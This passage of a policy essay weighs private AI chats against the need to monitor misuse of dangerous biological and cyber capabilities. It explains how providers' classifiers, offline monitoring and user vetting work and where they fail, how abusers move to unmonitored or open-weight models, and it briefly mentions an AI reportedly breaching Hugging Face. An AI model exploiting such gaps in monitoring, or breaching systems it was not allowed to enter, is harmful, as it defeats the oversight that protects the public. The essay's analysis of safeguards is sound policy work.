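### Are private AI chats a new question?

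Christakis and Swire present both sides without fully committing to either. The case for treating AI chats as new begins with Meta's own product writing half the conversation. A government that wants access is therefore asking Meta to remain able to read what people say to its chatbot, which seems a smaller demand than opening a private exchange between two people. Meta has also built a product whose answers it can't inspect, which has no close equivalent in encrypted messaging.

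The opposite view is that the important choice hasn't changed. A company decides to offer encryption, users decide to use it, and anyone who prefers an ordinary chatbot can still have one. Whether the state should interfere still depends on how what investigators would gain compares with the loss of privacy and security for everyone else, almost none of whom interest the police.

The first view is more convincing about the chatbot's answers. Regulators can test how Meta's model responds to dangerous questions without reading real users' chats, and nobody has a privacy interest in stopping them. The second view is more convincing about users' messages, because someone who describes an illness to a chatbot reveals as much as they would to a friend, and may be franker.

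AI chats are also an easier target for legislators for a practical reason. Giving police access to an encrypted messenger means adding a weakness to a system designed to have none, while a law against unreadable AI chats would only make Meta run its chatbot the way OpenAI runs ChatGPT. It wouldn't affect messages between friends unless one of them asked the AI to summarise the chat. Christakis and Swire argue that an assistant inside an encrypted messenger should match the privacy that the messenger's provider has already promised, whereas the maker of a standalone chatbot has made no such promise and can still choose how private to make it.

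### What Christakis recommends

Christakis's June 2026 study makes nineteen recommendations to AI companies, courts, regulators and legislators in Europe and the United States. He would adjust the existing rules on police requests, lawsuits and data breaches rather than create a whole new body of law for chatbots, and he would combine those rules with technical limits on what companies can read. He wants both because a company can change its policy and a court can override it, as one did when it ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted.

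The technical part builds on Sealed Mode, an idea from the first half of his study. In a sealed conversation, the company would not use what people wrote for training or advertising. It would keep the conversation only briefly, protect it with encryption suited to the service, and keep any personalisation inside the sealed system. Incognito Chat meets most of these conditions and is stricter about personalisation, because it remembers nothing between sessions.

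Sealed Mode also allows human review in narrowly defined cases, but only with the user's consent. Like user reports in Incognito Chat, this would be little help against someone planning an attack.

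## What follows for misuse of more dangerous AI capabilities?

American and European laws require the largest AI developers to plan for severe risks but let them choose most of the safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI try to keep their models from helping with biological weapons and serious cyberattacks by blocking dangerous answers, looking for misuse afterwards, and vetting the people who get the fullest access. Looking for misuse afterwards requires a readable record. Blocking and vetting depend less on such a record, but both work better with one.

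### What the newest models can do

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's Preparedness Framework, its plan for severe risks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

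For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher threshold if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. MCNAIR, in a review posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic already treats several models as past the lower threshold. One of them is Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic judged in September to be below the higher threshold.

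In September, Anthropic (2026) described operations it had disrupted since December 2025, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Only one of them used its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Stronger safeguards may have kept abusers away, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had only come out in June, and the report covers only what Anthropic caught. CNN's McPhillips reports that over 30 days Anthropic identified about 35 distinct research efforts with potentially concerning biological activity. These efforts were not necessarily malicious, since work on a vaccine can raise the same concerns as work on a weapon.

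### How far the safety plans depend on reading conversations

In October 2024, Anthropic planned four layers of protection for its more dangerous models: access controls, classifiers that block harmful exchanges as they happen, slower classifiers that examine conversations afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Anthropic (2026) still publishes the plan. The slower classifiers can be more thorough because no user is waiting for an answer. Anthropic intended to use the slower classifiers' findings to update the faster ones, so the blocking would depend partly on the monitoring.

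Later documents describe the same arrangement. In 2025, Anthropic described using more powerful offline classifiers to look for jailbreaks, and one of its risk reports from 2026 still lists offline monitoring among the company's protections against biological weapons.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy is more flexible. At the lower biological threshold, it recommends that developers restrict what a model will do "and/or" quickly detect and act on violations, and make a strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably defeat these measures. A chatbot that nobody can monitor could meet this recommendation through restrictions alone, but its developer would have to make that case without seeing how people attack it.

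Some of the evidence could come from testing. Anthropic built an automated system that searches for weaknesses in its biological classifiers and compared it with outsiders who had done the same in return for rewards. Anthropic reports in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, that the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and equalled it in the other. The system took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the reward programmes. Testing like this doesn't require access to anyone's private conversations. However, the comparisons covered only eight questions, all set by Anthropic, and an attacker with similar tools might also find weaknesses faster than a person could.

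Stopping cyber misuse depends more on detection. Anthropic writes in the roadmap that stopping espionage "requires more than blocking individual AI outputs" and can involve investigating patterns across many users. By January 2027, it aims to have software that can run these investigations with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. Fewer employees would then read people's conversations, but the software would still need access to them.

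Records also help when a company forgets to switch a safeguard on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. OpenAI may have had a similar gap. It believes the safeguards in its products would have prevented its AI from breaching Hugging Face, which suggests they weren't fully in place where the incident began. A company that has kept readable records can search them for harm after it discovers such a gap, while the operator of an unreadable service could close the gap but couldn't check what had got through.

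### What still works when the content is hidden

The table shows which safeguards remain available in each setting, though none of them is perfect in any.

| Safeguard | Ordinary hosted model | Hosted model whose provider can't read the chats | Open-weight model on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Yes | Yes | Weak, because users can retrain the model |
| Classifiers that block at once | Yes | Yes, inside the private system | Only if the user keeps them |
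| Slower checks afterwards | Yes | Only if the private system keeps a copy | No |
| Investigation across accounts | Yes | At most, by comparing alerts | No |
| Vetting users | Yes | Yes, if the provider knows its customers | No |
| Testing before release | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the developer can't recall copies |

A provider that vets its users can rely partly on knowing who they are instead of knowing what they write. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone but keeps Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, for approved users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

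OpenAI divided access to Astra in a similar way. At launch, the public could use it for defensive tasks such as secure code review but not to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Fortune (2026) reports that a small group of testers got Astra's full cyber capabilities. They included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, most of which OpenAI declined to name.

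Vetting is compatible with zero data retention, because the provider knows which bank it is serving even if it keeps none of the bank's prompts. It fits badly with WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, where Meta doesn't know who is asking, although an anonymous token could in principle prove that its holder belongs to an approved programme without revealing their name. But vetting doesn't let the provider see what a dishonest employee, or a thief with stolen credentials, later does with the model.

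Blocking also becomes cruder when the provider can't investigate. If a provider has records, it can answer a doubtful question and look into the account afterwards. Without records, its software has to either answer or refuse immediately, and a cautious provider will end up refusing more innocent people.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that by September the company had changed its biology safeguards so that harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology triggered them 85% less often than when Fable 5 launched. Fable 5.1 still passed questions about life-science research, and security work such as penetration testing, to Anthropic's less capable Opus models. A legitimate researcher therefore gets a weaker answer instead of none. A private service could do the same inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). It could also learn about false alarms from its users, who have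 a reason to complain when it blocks a harmless question, but nobody has the same reason to report that it answered a dangerous one.

### Who could notice three kinds of attacker

Hiding an AI conversation matters most when nobody else is likely to notice the misuse in time.

| Who might notice | Mass fraud | Skilled cyber group | Lone person seeking biological help |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Scripts and translations across many accounts | Technical requests that add up to an attack | The questions |
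| Messaging company | Bulk registrations, messages to strangers, user reports | Little, if the members keep to themselves | Nothing, if the person tells nobody |
| Third party | A bank, from unusual payments | The attacked organisation, from activity on its network | A DNA-synthesis firm, if the person places an order |

Blocking requests does little against mass fraud, because a request to translate "How was your day?" is harmless. But fraudsters have to contact many strangers and persuade some of them to send money. WhatsApp can ban their accounts and a bank can delay a suspicious payment, and neither needs to know whether AI wrote the messages. If the developer couldn't read its users' conversations, investigators would lose evidence like the refund demands that scammers pasted into ChatGPT, but other companies could still try to stop the fraud.

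A cyber group eventually has to interact with its target's systems, so the target may notice, but perhaps too late, especially if the attackers use a flaw that no security software recognises. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign on its own servers and then warned the affected organisations, some of which the attackers had already broken into. The developer's records probably add more to what others can see for cyber groups than for the other two kinds of attacker. Cyber groups may also get smaller, and an attacker who works alone leaves no messages to accomplices in a messenger. According to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO, Anthropic says that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills and that even a lone individual can now create threats that weren't possible a year ago.

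Very few companies may notice a lone person seeking help with biological misuse. A DNA-synthesis firm can check a customer's identity and the sequence they order, but only once they place an order. Before then, the AI developer may be the only company with any evidence of the plan, and the plan may not be clear even if the developer can read the conversation. In the five cases of biological misuse that McPhillips describes, users had tried to hide the purpose of their research.

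Blocking requests is more useful here than against fraud, because some of the information is dangerous no matter who asks for it. A chatbot with good classifiers could therefore prevent much of the harm even if its provider couldn't read the conversations. But if the classifiers failed, nobody would know to warn the police or the DNA synthesis company, and the possible harm is far greater than from fraud.

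### Would misuse simply move elsewhere?

People who know that a service is monitored may go elsewhere, which makes monitoring less effective. Suppose services that keep logs receive 700 of 1,000 misuse attempts and detect half of those 700, or 350. If half of the 700 attempts move somewhere unmonitored, the services detect only 175.

The provider couldn't see this from its own figures. It would still detect half of the misuse on its service, and might mistake a fall in bans from 350 to 175 for success. Its false alarms would also be harder to justify, because if half the abusers leave while ordinary users stay, there would be about twice as many mistaken flags for each correct one.

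But the sum measures only detections, and harm also depends on how useful the alternatives are. Suppose that an undetected attempt on the logged services succeeds 20% of the time, and that detection always comes early enough to stop an attempt. With half of attempts detected, an attempt there has a 10% chance of success. The chance is also 10% on a service that is half as useful and detects nothing. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of 1,000 for three kinds of alternative.

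| Usefulness of the alternative | Nobody monitors | Monitoring, and nobody moves | Monitoring, and half move |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the logged services | 200 | 130 | 165 |
| Half as good | 170 | 100 | 100 |
| A fifth as good | 152 | 82 | 61 |

If the alternatives are just as good, displacement cancels half the benefit of monitoring. If they are only a fifth as good, driving abusers away does more good than keeping them on the monitored service. Monitoring is no worse than having none in any of these cases, but displacement is a good reason to expect less from it and to ask whether the remaining benefit justifies the loss of privacy.

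The alternatives also have to be easy to use, and so far many abusers haven't made the effort to switch. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned her first, and the Cambodian scammers pasted their victims' messages into a service whose operator investigates scams. However, these examples come from companies' own investigations, so they wouldn't include people who had moved elsewhere.

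The people who move are probably more careful and more skilled than those who stay. If the 350 attempts that move elsewhere include most of the ones likely to succeed, the averages in the table are too optimistic. Where people go also matters, because an abuser who switches to Incognito Chat avoids human review but still faces model refusals and blocking classifiers, while someone with an open-weight model may face neither.

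### How far behind are open-weight models?

Hosted models have been ahead of those that anyone can download, but the gap is now short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimates from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The research group Epoch AI puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

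If Epoch AI's gap holds, anyone could download a model with roughly Astra's cyber skills by March or early April 2027, and no developer could ban its users or take it back. This date is rough, because the gap may change and a benchmark score doesn't guarantee success against a real company's defences. Neither estimate measures help with biological weapons, so that gap could be longer or shorter.

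The largest downloadable models need far more computing power than an ordinary PC has, so many users would have to rent it. A company that rents out powerful computers could check who its customers are, much as an AI developer vets users of its most capable models, and it wouldn't need to read what they type to do so.

The gap also depends partly on monitoring. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says that this often happens on an industrial scale, through thousands of fake accounts, and calls it a safety risk because the new model can have the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. It has changed its API to make one known technique harder, but a company finds coordinated activity across thousands of accounts most easily in its own records. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying its work, but that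 doesn't make the safety argument wrong, since a distilled model that anyone can download would shorten the time before others could misuse the same abilities.

### Does monitoring mainly buy time?

One view is that a provider's monitoring only delays misuse by the few months it takes open-weight models to catch up. This is most convincing for abilities that become dangerous at a fixed level. Someone who wants to make a known biological weapon needs a model that is good enough, not the best one available. Anthropic first released models with its biological classifiers in May 2025. Even if open-weight models were a year behind, some would by now match those models' general abilities. They may not be equally helpful with weapons, and an attacker would still need materials and practical skill, but monitoring the newest Claude doesn't prevent misuse of a 2025 model that somebody has already downloaded.

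The other view is that monitoring keeps its value because each new hosted model may be able to do something that no downloadable model can, and the provider can watch for misuse of that ability from the first day. If a hosted model crosses the higher biological threshold before any open-weight model does, records of how people use it could matter a great deal. Monitoring also has benefits besides delay. A provider that investigates misuse can warn the targets of an attack, and its report to the police can be useful even if the suspect could have used other models.

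The first view seems right about any particular ability, and the second about monitoring as a whole. For cyberattacks, the delay is valuable in itself. Attackers and defenders need the same skill, so a defender who gets a better model first can find and repair a flaw before an attacker has a model that can find it. This is why OpenAI gave critical infrastructure organisations early access to Astra's full capabilities, and why Anthropic lets everyone use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws but not to exploit them.

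Six months isn't long for this work. If a security team finds a flaw in the first month and the software's maker releases a fix in the second, but a hospital doesn't install it until the ninth, anyone with a comparable open-weight model will have had two or three months to exploit the flaw there. Early access will mostly benefit organisations that are already well protected unless slower ones, such as hospitals and water companies, install fixes sooner. Governments could use the time best by helping them do so.

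Biological defences take longer to build than software fixes. Once Anthropic determines that its models have reached the higher threshold, it plans to identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon and recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond to such threats early. It would be better to start before then, because wider screening of DNA orders, faster detection of outbreaks and stocks of protective equipment can each take years to put in place. These measures would help whether an attacker had used a monitored chatbot, a private one, a model run at home or no AI at all.
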